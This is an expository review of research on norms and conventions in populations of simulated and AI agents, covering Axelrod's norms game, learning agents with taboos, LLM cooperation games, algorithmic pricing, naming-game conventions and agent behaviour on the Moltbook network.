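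People may not be built this way either. Galan and Izquierdo cite Yamagishi and Takahashi's observation that we may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but seldom at the colleagues who didn't complain about it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that rules about how to enforce norms vary substantially between societies, which suggests that people learn these rules and don't just apply a fixed level of vengefulness.

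Even with the link, Axelrod's result doesn't hold up well in longer runs. When Galan and Izquierdo ran the full version 1,000 times, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as he had found, but it usually collapsed over hundreds of thousands of generations. They explain that once hardly anyone defects, the few remaining defections are ones that almost nobody can see, so an agent that overlooks one is also unlikely to be caught. This gives forgiving agents a small advantage, and as they spread, forgiveness becomes safer still. If the others punish only a tenth of the time, an agent does better by overlooking a defection whenever *S* is below 12%, compared with 1.2% before.

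Vengefulness can also decline by chance. While nobody defects, it doesn't affect an agent's payoff, so selection doesn't act on it and it drifts up or down. By the time a bold agent appears, there may be hardly anyone left to punish it. This matters for the removal test because the population can keep complying for a while after the enforcement has gone. A log from that period would show full compliance and no punishments, as would a log from a population that would punish the first offender severely.

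Several other changes also reversed Axelrod's result:

- **Milder punishment of non-punishers.** With both the cost and the penalty cut to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. In the original, an agent can gain at most 3 per round by defecting, but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish.
- **Fewer random changes to the traits.** At a tenth of the original mutation rate, the norm collapsed much sooner, because enforcement could drift further between one defection and the next.
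- **A different method of selection.** When the program repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the one with the higher score, the norm almost always collapsed in the long run.

Raising the gain from defection from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect and kept the norm in place in almost all runs. Agents then defected often enough that others regularly had occasion to punish them, so forgiving them remained risky. Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues, in *Overcoming Omniscience in Axelrod's Model*, object that the model makes information available to every agent, which is unrealistic for independent programs.

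Axelrod's idea that punishing non-punishers can support a norm for a while still holds. But his five runs of 100 generations were too short to show that a norm would last, and anyone who watches a population of agents for a week has much the same problem.

### Learning agents and a pointless taboo

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied punishment with agents that learn from their own experience. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, they put eight reinforcement learners at a time in a small grid world with berries of 24 colours. A berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. The poison has no effect for 100 steps, after which every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one was poisonous.

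Each agent can also fire a beam at another. The shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In some populations the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that eats it is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, a net gain of 15, so a hit gains points on average if the target is more than 57% likely to be marked. Eating a taboo berry brings 4 points but risks a loss of 35, so an agent does better not to eat it once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%, even when there is nothing else to eat.

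Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, a taboo on a poisonous berry, and taboos on both that berry and a harmless one. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first learned to stop shooting unmarked agents, then to shoot marked ones, and finally to avoid the forbidden berry. Adding the taboo on the harmless berry caused more punishment early on. Later, however, agents with two taboos were better at avoiding the poison and ate fewer taboo berries overall than agents with one, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

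The proposed explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more practice, because there are more violations to see and punish. An agent that has learned to enforce one taboo can enforce the other in the same way. Some populations with one taboo also relapsed into shooting unmarked agents, but none with two did. However, every correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, and every mistaken one lowers it by 55. In the 2020 version of the study, the second taboo raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training. The 2022 version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, reports an improvement in overall returns.

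The populations without a taboo show what happens when the scheme is missing from the start. Their agents could still shoot one another but lacked the marks and the bounty, which the environment supplies. The agents in the other populations were more like bounty hunters paid for each offender than disapproving neighbours. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to law in medieval Iceland, which also relied on private enforcement. They acknowledge that they supplied the taboos and did not show how norms arise.

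The harmless berry is a better subject for a removal test than the poisonous one, because the punishment beam is the agents' only reason to avoid it. If the experimenters disabled the beam late in training and let the agents keep learning, and the agents went back to eating the harmless berry, that would show that punishment had been maintaining the taboo.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents learn what to punish. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would approve of a given behaviour. The designers also gave each agent a built-in motive to punish behaviour that it predicts the group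 disapproves of.

This makes small accidents grow. Suppose that early in training, agents happen to zap those that have just taken from a common store slightly more often than they zap others. The classifiers learn this pattern, the built-in motive leads more agents to zap takers, and the record becomes more lopsided. Soon agents are punished for taking from the store. In two simulated problems where agents do better by cooperating, such groups had less free-riding and earned more per agent than they otherwise would have. They could also settle on a norm that was worse for them than another.

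Vinitsky and colleagues explain their rule for recording approval with a driver's horn. Every moment when you could honk at another driver but don't counts as approval. This seems to overcount approval, since a driver may disapprove silently or be looking the other way. If each agent in range fires at an offender 20% of the time, the record will contain four approvals for every disapproval, even if all of the agents object.

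The classifier is still the closest thing in these simulations to a normative expectation, because it predicts how the group will react and not just what its members do. But it predicts who will get zapped, which an agent could do without thinking the punishment was deserved. The designers also supplied the motive to punish, so removing the beam would test whether the agents maintain a particular rule, but not whether they would have enforced any rule without that motive.

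Later work has increasingly used language models. NormGym, for example, combines a similar scheme of marks and penalties with language models as newcomers.

### Language models that can punish

According to Anagnou and Salge, Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) showed that LLM agents can evolve the practice of punishing those who fail to punish, which Axelrod added to his simulation. When prompts described the agents as highly bold and vengeful, almost all the agents in two of ten runs cheated and punished those that punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues think the agents saw punishing cheaters as "behavior that disrupted order".

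In those two runs, punishment protected the cheats, so removing it might have reduced cheating. An investigator who assumed that punishment always supports cooperation would expect the opposite. Recording which acts agents punish therefore helps an investigator predict what removing punishment will do.

In *Cultural evolution of cooperation among LLM agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a game in which twelve agents, all running the same model, decide over twelve rounds how much to give one another. Each agent writes its strategy as a single sentence. The better-scoring half survive to the next generation, and new agents replace the rest, reading the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies. Anagnou and Salge report that over ten generations, giving increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined among those running GPT-4o, and often collapsed among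 those running Gemini 1.5 Flash. These were 2024 models, and results also varied between runs of the same model.

In some runs, agents could also spend resources to punish one another. Claude agents did so sparingly and ended up with somewhat higher scores. Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. Claude agents became more generous even without this option, so this kind of punishment wasn't necessary for their generosity. But their generosity may still have depended on sanctions, because an agent can also punish a stingy partner by giving it nothing.

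Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, came closer to a full removal test, though only with rule-based agents. In their simulation, ten villagers fish in a shared lake that holds at most 300 fish. The more fish remain, the more each villager catches for the same effort, and the stock regrows fastest when the lake is half full. At that level, the stock gains 45 fish per round (4.5 per villager) in the rich version of the lake and 15 in the harsh version. Villagers can penalise those who take more than the group's limit.

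When Gupta and colleagues disabled penalties at round 15, cooperation among the rule-based villagers declined quickly and the fish ran out sooner than when penalties continued. One would expect this if the penalties had been maintaining cooperation. Axelrod's problem of who will bear the burden of enforcement hardly arises here, though, because in the published settings an agent loses nothing by punishing.

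They then let seven language models play the villagers. In each round, the models chose how hard to fish and whom to punish, proposed a policy for the community, and voted on the proposals. Every villager then saw the winning policy. The prompts gave no formula linking effort to payoff. In the rich version, populations running DeepSeek-R1 often lasted almost to the 50-round limit, while those running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically collapsed after about 30 rounds.

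Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of this design to see what sustained cooperation. Without voting or information about how the others were doing, populations lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. With voting alone, populations that began with selfish attitudes lasted 38 rounds. The shared policy evidently helped, perhaps because each villager simply followed a written instruction. But the researchers never removed punishment from the language-model version, so its effect on these populations is unknown. A written policy that villagers adopt by vote is also closer to a by-law than to an unwritten norm.

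The experimenters in all of these studies supplied both a goal and a sanction, but they left different things to the agents:

| Experiment | Goal supplied | Sanction supplied | Left to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's simulation | Payoffs that decide who leaves offspring | Punishment of defectors and non-punishers | How bold and vengeful to become, through selection |
| Berry taboos | Points for berries | A beam, with a bounty for hitting taboo-breakers | Learning to enforce the taboos and obey them |
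| Public sanctions | Rewards, plus a motive to punish with the group | A zapping beam | Which behaviour to punish |
| Axelrod's game with LLM agents | Success that decides which strategies spread | Punishment of cheats and non-punishers | Whose behaviour counts as disruptive |
| Giving game | An instruction to finish with as many units as possible | Costly punishment, in some runs | A strategy, in one sentence |
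| Shared lake with LLM agents | A warning that villagers die if their payoff falls below zero | A deduction from another villager's payoff | The policy, and whom to punish |

In the giving game, three models with the same payoffs behaved in three different ways, so Anagnou and Salge's view that the payoffs largely determine such results seems too strong there.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

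The test is simplest when the sanction is a separate act, like a beam or a fine. In the giving game, refusing to give may be an offence or a punishment for one. An investigator can't just block refusals, because then everyone would have to give, and the pattern would look perfect even if no agent had been maintaining it. A price cut can also be either an offence or a punishment in a market where algorithms answer an undercutter with a price war.

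A better test is to hide the agents' records from one another. Suppose an agent refuses 70% of partners who were stingy to others but only 10% of those who were generous. It is punishing stinginess, whereas an agent that refuses 40% of both kinds is just stingy. With the records hidden, the first agent can no longer tell which partners were stingy. If generosity then fades across the population, targeted refusals were probably maintaining it. Visible records can also lead to mistaken punishment, since a third agent may see only that the punisher gave nothing and punish it in turn. Galan and Izquierdo mention such misunderstandings as a risk wherever withdrawing cooperation is the only way to punish.

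Anagnou and Salge warn that LLM agents may also apologise for a breach and then repeat it. Suppose 40 agents are fined for replying late and 38 of them apologise, but 30 of the 40 are late again next time, the same number as among 40 late agents that weren't fined. If the investigators abolish the fines, the apologies will stop, and anyone who measures the norm by what agents write will wrongly conclude that the fines were maintaining punctuality.

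A sanction may also fail to threaten anything an agent acts to protect. A fine in points gives an agent little reason to change its behaviour if the points buy nothing and it has no instruction to collect them, and an agent can't respond to a downvote that never enters its context. If such agents keep to a pattern after the sanction is removed, that doesn't show they internalised it, because the sanction never influenced them. Investigators can check for this before removing the sanction by varying the size of the penalty. If late replies stay at 30% whether the fine is 1 point or 50, the fine doesn't threaten anything the agents act to protect.

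A fine can change behaviour even if it takes no points, because agents learn from it what the others object to. Disabling fines also removes that information. To separate the two effects, the investigators could announce fines without deducting points in one copy of the population, and remove both the fines and the announcements in another. If punctuality lasts in the first copy and fades in the second, the agents were responding to the announcements and not to the loss of points.

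## Testing whether a different pattern could have arisen

Agents can use rewards and punishments to maintain a pattern even if no other pattern could have arisen. Anagnou and Salge don't count such a pattern as a norm, because they consider norms to be somewhat arbitrary.

### Crop shares in Indian villages

Anagnou and Salge give an example from sharecropping, in which a labourer works a landowner's field and the two divide the harvest. They cite survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, which the economist H. Peyton Young discusses in *The Economics of Convention* (1996). Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even where soil, rainfall and the size of landholdings were similar.

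Unreliable harvests help explain why people share crops. Suppose a field yields 100 sacks in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally common. A labourer who pays a fixed rent of 35 sacks keeps 65 in a good year and only 5 in a bad one. A labourer who hands over half the crop keeps 50 or 20. Both average 35 sacks a year, but the second is much less likely to go hungry. A 60–40 split would also spread the risk, so unreliable harvests don't explain why the share is half. Once a village has settled on half, a landowner who offers less will presumably struggle to find labourers, and a labourer who asks for more will struggle to find a field.

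Contracts that state the same shares may still differ in what each side earns. For example, a landowner with better soil might offer the usual half but make the labourer pay for the seed. *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (2016) points out that the village studies compared only the stated terms, and asks whether the uniformity would disappear if researchers compared earnings instead.

Surroundings can also shape a custom without fully determining it. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, predicted that farm contracts would form patches of nearly uniform terms with abrupt boundaries, and found considerable support for this in Illinois. The differences between regions roughly followed average economic conditions, but terms were nearly uniform within each region even though conditions there varied a lot. Two similar villages with different terms are therefore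 better evidence that a custom is arbitrary than two distant regions with different terms, because the regions may have different soil.

Anagnou and Salge trace this arbitrariness to punishment. They cite Boyd and Richerson's 1992 finding that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other effects. The behaviour a group ends up enforcing then depends on the group's history. If rainfall fixed the share, we could explain it without mentioning the villagers' expectations.

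### Running the population again

The last of Anagnou and Salge's three tests is whether a different pattern could have arisen. Investigators can't restart a village, but they can restart a population of programs many times and see whether it settles on different patterns. The new populations need empty memories, because programs that remember the old pattern will probably continue it. They also need the same models, task and communication channels. If half of the runs use a newer model, a difference between runs may only reflect the change of model.

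A handful of runs is not enough to show that only one outcome is possible. If a population would settle on an alternative 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that the alternative will not appear in any of ten runs. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The investigator also has to decide what counts as a different pattern. If two populations of delivery robots settle on speeds of 1.50 and 1.51 metres per second, the difference is too small to count as a difference in custom. It is reasonable to require that the populations differ from each other clearly more than members of the same population do.

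### A race for speed and a cartel of algorithms

Anagnou and Salge report that Budish and colleagues (2015) modelled the speed race between high-frequency trading firms as a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, two firms compete for a profit of 10. If they are equally fast, they split it; otherwise the faster firm gets it. A faster link costs 3.

| | Stay slow | Buy speed |
|---|---|---|
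| **Stay slow** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Buy speed** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each firm does better by buying speed whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up with 2 instead of 5. The same happens when an even faster link becomes available, so restarting the market wouldn't change the outcome.

A sanction could change that. Suppose a slow firm could impose a loss of 3 on a rival that bought speed. Buying speed against a slow rival would then earn 4, less than the 5 from staying slow, so both firms staying slow would also be an equilibrium. Some markets might settle there while others raced. But the real firms cannot punish one another for being fast. Budish and colleagues instead blame the race on the market processing orders continuously. If it collected orders for a short interval and executed them together, a tiny advantage in speed would be worth little and the race would stop.

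Pricing algorithms can punish one another. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let reinforcement learners set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, usually with two sellers. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will bring in the long run, given the prices that both sellers charged recently. After every period it corrects one estimate:

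new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns and δ sets how much weight it gives later profits. If α is 0.1, δ is 0.9, the old estimate is 100, the profit is 12 and the best next estimate is 100, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (12 + 0.9 × 100) = 100.2. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another at random. It starts with no information about the market and can't send messages to its rival.

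After hundreds of thousands of periods, the algorithms typically charged prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and both gradually returned to the earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues look for punishment because high prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier study, Waltman and Kaymak had found that algorithms that had no memory and gave no weight to later profits held back output, and so raised prices, even more than algorithms that did both. Algorithms without memory can't punish past behaviour, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

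Anagnou and Salge report that Calvano and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with identical settings and that the final prices varied from run to run. The pattern therefore passes Anagnou and Salge's tests. It is also a norm by Axelrod's definition, since the algorithms usually act in a certain way and punish deviation.

But only the exact price varies between runs. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, which is what would worry a customer or a regulator. The rerun test therefore counts against "keep prices high" as a candidate norm, while "charge this particular price" passes.

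An "ought" is also hard to find in the table of estimates. An algorithm holds its price because cutting it has led to lower profits, much as a shopkeeper pays a gang to avoid broken windows. Members of a human cartel may see a price-cutter as a cheat, and they may then have a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The algorithms have something like an empirical expectation, since their prices depend on what the rival has done. But they have nothing that represents what the rival thinks they should do, so "collusion" describes their behaviour better than "norm" does.

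### The naming game

Language models face a simpler problem in Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They used the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. The main version has 24 agents, all running on the same model, and works as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten names, which are single letters, without seeing the other's choice.
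3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers its own last five interactions, including both choices and the points.

The prompt instructs agents to maximise their own points but doesn't mention that they belong to a population. The program shuffles the list of names every time, so agents can't coordinate by picking the first one.

If a share *p* of possible partners would choose a name, an agent that also chooses it earns 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 points on average. When all ten names are equally popular, every choice loses 35 points. If 80% of the others use one name, choosing it earns 70 points. Agents therefore gain by matching whoever they meet, although nobody rewards them for agreement across the whole group.

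The populations still agreed on a name. With three of the four models, a single name became dominant within about 15 rounds of pairings. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from 26 names.

Different runs ended on different names, but they ended on some names much more often than others. Sometimes this reflected the models' own preferences. When the list included the whole alphabet, individual agents strongly preferred "A" and the populations always settled on it. But with the ten letters of the main experiment, populations of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 still favoured certain letters, even though the individual agents had no significant preference in their first choice.

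To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and examined what Llama 3.1 did after each possible history.

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One interaction, averaged over the possible histories | 48.7% |
| It chose M and met Q, then chose Q and met M | 84.8% |
| It chose Q and met M, then chose M and met Q | 54.9% |
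| Two interactions, averaged over the most likely histories | 56.3% |

The histories in the third and fourth rows are the same except that M and Q are swapped. If the agent treated the letters alike, it would choose M 15.2% of the time in the fourth row, because it chose Q 15.2% of the time in the third. The preference for M appears only when an agent has a confusing history. An investigator who takes a baseline from fresh, isolated copies will therefore miss it, and could mistake a bias in the model for pure social influence.

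Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established names. They started with populations whose members remembered only one name, and added committed agents that always used the other. The rest kept the old name unless the number of committed agents passed a threshold, in which case the whole population switched. Experiments with people have put this threshold at about 25% of the population. With language models it ranged from 2% (about one agent in a population of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and on which name the population had started with. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

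### Larger populations

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of agents affects the outcome. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short". An agent that remembers up to five interactions with two words can have 1,365 different memories. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for each memory, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. This let them study populations far too large to run with real models.

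In groups of 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individuals already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. Individual agents had nearly the same tendencies for "her" and "his" in all four models, but populations running on Qwen and Phi favoured "her" while those running on GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

As populations grew, the favoured word won more often. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. This size depended on the model and the word pair. It was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". For two word pairs, large Llama populations stopped reaching agreement.

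Luck matters less in a large group. Suppose each agent chooses one of two words 52% of the time. Among 24 agents, the other word has a 34% chance of being ahead after everyone has chosen once, and it may then spread. Among 10,000 agents, its chance of being ahead is about 1 in 30,000. The real process is more complicated because preferences depend on memory, but Flint and colleagues also attribute the varied outcomes of small populations to early random fluctuations.

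Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared word can be a norm in a small population but not in a large one. Above the threshold population size, they call the shared word social scaffolding, like the trading race. In some of these cases, the other word would also be stable if everyone already used it, but populations that start with empty memories never settle on it.

This verdict is awkward because the agents in a population of 20,000 match, fail and adapt in the same way as those in a population of 24. If only one group has a norm, the difference can't lie in how the members treat one another.

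### What the models may already know

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the naming game shows conventions forming spontaneously. Language models were probably trained on research about coordination games, so they may recognise the situation and reproduce the behaviour that research describes. An observer who sees only the agents' choices couldn't tell whether they were doing this or working out a convention for themselves.

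Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They predicted the ending less reliably, though many still got it right. Barrie and Törnberg think disguising the names wouldn't help, since a model could still recognise the structure. They would find a completely new game more convincing, but then researchers would need a new theory of human behaviour to compare the results with.

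Their other objection is that the program discards an agent's alternatives after a match, so it is trivial that the agent repeats the successful name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is standard in the naming game, and that the interesting question is how pairs who have agreed on different names ever reach a common one. Flint and colleagues' simulations are a better answer, because their agents drop only their oldest memory and can always choose either word, yet most of the populations agree.

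On training data, the reply argues that recognising the game doesn't tell an agent which name to choose, because the names are all equally good. Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every model answered "one player" every time. An agent that believed this and stuck to its first successful name would make agreement harder, because different pairs start with different names. Knowledge of how populations behave therefore can't easily explain the result. The reply adds that committed agents could overturn a name and that some Llama 3.1 populations switched names unprompted, neither of which fits a memorised script.

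The reply doesn't rule out that training influenced the agents' strategy. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a name that had just worked and switched after its first failure. A model could have learned this simple rule from the literature, and the rule may well be enough to bring a population to agreement, so Barrie and Törnberg have a point about the word "spontaneous". But their objection does little to weaken the rerun test, which checks only whether a different outcome was possible. People also know that it's useful to agree on words. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention research in which economics students reached equilibrium more often than others did, but that doesn't make the students' agreements any less real.

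The prompt may matter more than the training data, because it gives the agents the goal of collecting points and a reward for matching. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed this incentive in *Who Is the Influencer?*. Their prompt describes only players repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing, with no mention of a reward or a goal of agreement. One agent at a time states a label, and another adds it to its memory of the last 20 labels it has heard. Populations running on a single model still came to agree, and which label won depended on chance.

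### Networks, memory and mixed models

Real agents seldom meet completely at random. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 members. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs whatever the network. One exception was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". With 10,000 agents, "she" won every run when anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four fixed partners.

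The network could also determine whether agents agreed at all. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when anyone could meet anyone, but always did when each agent had four fixed partners. They again failed to agree when the program reshuffled the partners before every interaction. Investigators who rerun a population therefore have to reproduce who talks to whom. Otherwise they may find a different outcome and wrongly conclude that the original population could have reached it.

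The position of committed agents in a network also affects how many are needed to overturn a pattern. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, committed agents typically had to make up 3% of the population to change its word if they held the well-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had few connections.

A single population can split, much as the Indian villages did. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games with 16 agents on eight networks, where each agent had three partners. Networks with tightly knit clusters kept more rival names than networks that mixed agents better. Agents with longer memories settled more slowly in the well-mixed networks but more quickly in the clustered ones, where they usually settled on several names rather than one.

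Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested what the agents' choices depend on. An agent might choose the name that has earned it the most points, or the one it predicts its partner will use. Suppose that its last three interactions were as follows:

| Agent chose | Partner chose | Points |
|---|---|---|
| P | J | −50 |
| P | P | 100 |
| Q | J | −50 |

P has earned the agent 25 points on average, and every other name has earned nothing or lost points, so an agent guided by past rewards would choose P. But its partners chose J two times out of three, so an agent guided by predictions of its partner's choice would expect 150 × 2/3 − 50 = 50 points from J and choose it. The prediction rule described the agents' choices well, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert take as a sign that the agents adapt to beliefs about their partners. This is some evidence of empirical expectations, though the prompt told the agents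 to work out which name was most likely to succeed.

Many deployed systems combine different models. Minegishi and colleagues mixed strong, medium and weak models from the same family in equal numbers and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. With only two models, tested in four families, it won 67% to 83% of runs. The labels were meaningless strings, so no label was a better answer than another. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that stronger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently, so other agents receive more consistent labels from them. When three models of similar size from different families were mixed, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, which is close to the one-third expected by chance.

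These mixed populations pass the rerun test, since the weaker models sometimes win. But anyone who supplies the strongest agents has a good chance of choosing the convention for everyone else.

### Norms that every society would reach

The nearly universal ban on incest passes the test only because of rare exceptions such as Roman Egypt. A rule without exceptions would fail it. Suppose every village in a dry region has fifty families and one well that refills by 1,000 litres a day. Every village ends up with a daily limit of 20 litres per family, because a higher limit leaves someone without water and a lower one wastes it. Villagers watch each other at the well and scold anyone who takes more. The limit would still fail the test, because the villages would reach the same one however many times we restarted them.

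The limit could still be a norm under the definitions given by Bicchieri, by Brennan and his co-authors, and by Westra and Andrews. In all three, a norm depends on what holds it in place now, and none mentions whether a different pattern could have arisen.

Bicchieri's definition doesn't need a condition about alternatives to exclude the trading race, because a firm would keep buying speed even if it learned that every other firm disapproved. Anagnou and Salge's condition is more useful to researchers who can observe behaviour but can't measure expectations.

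The test's results also depend on how precisely we describe a pattern. "Share the harvest" might hold in every village where crops often fail, while "give the landowner half" holds only in some. In the naming game, agents follow the rule "use the name that others use" in nearly every run, but they follow "use Q" in only some. An investigator could make many patterns pass or fail by choosing a narrower or broader description, so the test is a poor way to decide whether something is a norm.

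This test is better used to learn how easily a pattern can be replaced. If similar populations settle on different names, another name can probably last once enough agents adopt it. If they always end up with the same name, an operator who wants a different one may have to change the model, the network or the rewards. An outcome that is stable but never arises by itself also matters here, because an operator could establish it deliberately.

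### Whether the naming game produces a convention or a social norm

Lewis's condition about alternatives is weaker than Anagnou and Salge's, because it can be met even if a population would never reach the alternative unaided. His other conditions are harder for the naming game to meet.

| Lewis's condition | A population that has agreed on a name |
|---|---|
| Almost everyone conforms | Met |
| Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform | Doubtful. Agents seem to predict their next partner's choice, but they think they have only one partner |
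| Almost everyone has similar preferences | Met, if points stand in for preferences |
| Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform | Met for the current partner, since a match is worth 150 points more than a mismatch |
| An alternative would work in the same way | Met, since any shared name earns 100 points |
| All of this is common knowledge | Not met, because the agents don't know that the population exists |

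So, strictly speaking, these populations don't have a convention in Lewis's sense. An experimenter could partly fix this by telling the agents they will meet many different partners.

For Bicchieri, a convention requires a coordination game and agents that conform because they expect others to, but not common knowledge. The scoring makes the task a coordination game, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's results suggest that agents choose by predicting their partners' choices. Each agent mistakes its partners for a single player, but its prediction still guides its choice with whichever agent it meets. The shared name is therefore a convention, and so a descriptive norm, if "expectation" is read generously enough to include these predictions.

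The agents' use of the established name isn't a social norm. The game gives no agent any information about what its partner thinks it ought to do, and agents that want points have enough reason to match without that information. The 50-point loss for a mismatch isn't disapproval either, because the program takes the points from both agents, including the one that used the established name.

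## Judging whether agents on a public network have norms

In the naming game, the experimenters set the reward for a match at 100 points. Nobody set payoffs like these on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, so if its agents have norms, such payoffs can't explain them. But nobody controlled the conditions either, so researchers have to work mostly from what the agents wrote and when.

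### What agents do on Moltbook, and who stands behind them

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts and comments, vote on them, and follow one another. The site has thousands of topic communities, called submolts. Upvotes add to an agent's karma, a public score. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), many of these agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools.

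*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents take part in Moltbook. An agent's owner runs it with OpenClaw, an open-source program, and installs a file from Moltbook that instructs the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals. The agent carries out the checklist by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook doesn't pay for any of this, but it can quickly change what a great many agents do by editing the checklist.

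Whoever sets up an agent can add further instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints the rules for an agent called Sentinel, which include disengaging if another agent challenges it. If Sentinel goes quiet after criticism, it is following its instructions, so its silence is not evidence of how the community handles criticism.

It is unclear how many people are involved. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found nearly 107,000 X accounts linked to agent profiles, almost all of them to just one agent each. The two counts cover different dates and sets of agents. Of the linked X accounts, 71% had a default picture and no description, so some may not represent independent people.

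Li used posting rhythms to estimate how much people steered the agents. An agent that works through a checklist should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it on a whim makes those intervals less regular. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. The ratio was below 0.5 for 15.3% of the agents, which Li considers autonomous, and above 1 for 54.8%, which Li considers human-influenced, while the rest are unclear. As a check, Li looked at a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, as expected if closely supervised agents returned first.

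This method probably overstates human steering. On 5 February, during Li's study, Moltbook changed the interval between checks from about four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every half-hour for two days would score about 1.24 and count as human-influenced, even if its owner never touched it. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their study. Many of these agents' actions came less than a second apart, which suggests erratic software rather than people typing.

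Li also traced six viral phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. A striking pattern on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents came up with it themselves. It could still be a norm, because agents can adopt a pattern that a person started.

### Recurring post formats

The largest search for norms on Moltbook is by Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*. They merged ten datasets covering 27 January to 28 February, with 148,335 agents, about 1.04 million posts and 3.2 million comments. They then examined the 189 communities that had at least 100 posts:

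1. A program converted each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar content got similar numbers.
2. A second program sorted each community's posts into clusters, 861 in all.
3. A language model, GPT-5.1-nano, read the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster and judged whether they followed a norm (yes, maybe or no).

The model answered yes for 406 clusters. At least one of these turned up in 130 communities, or 68.8%.

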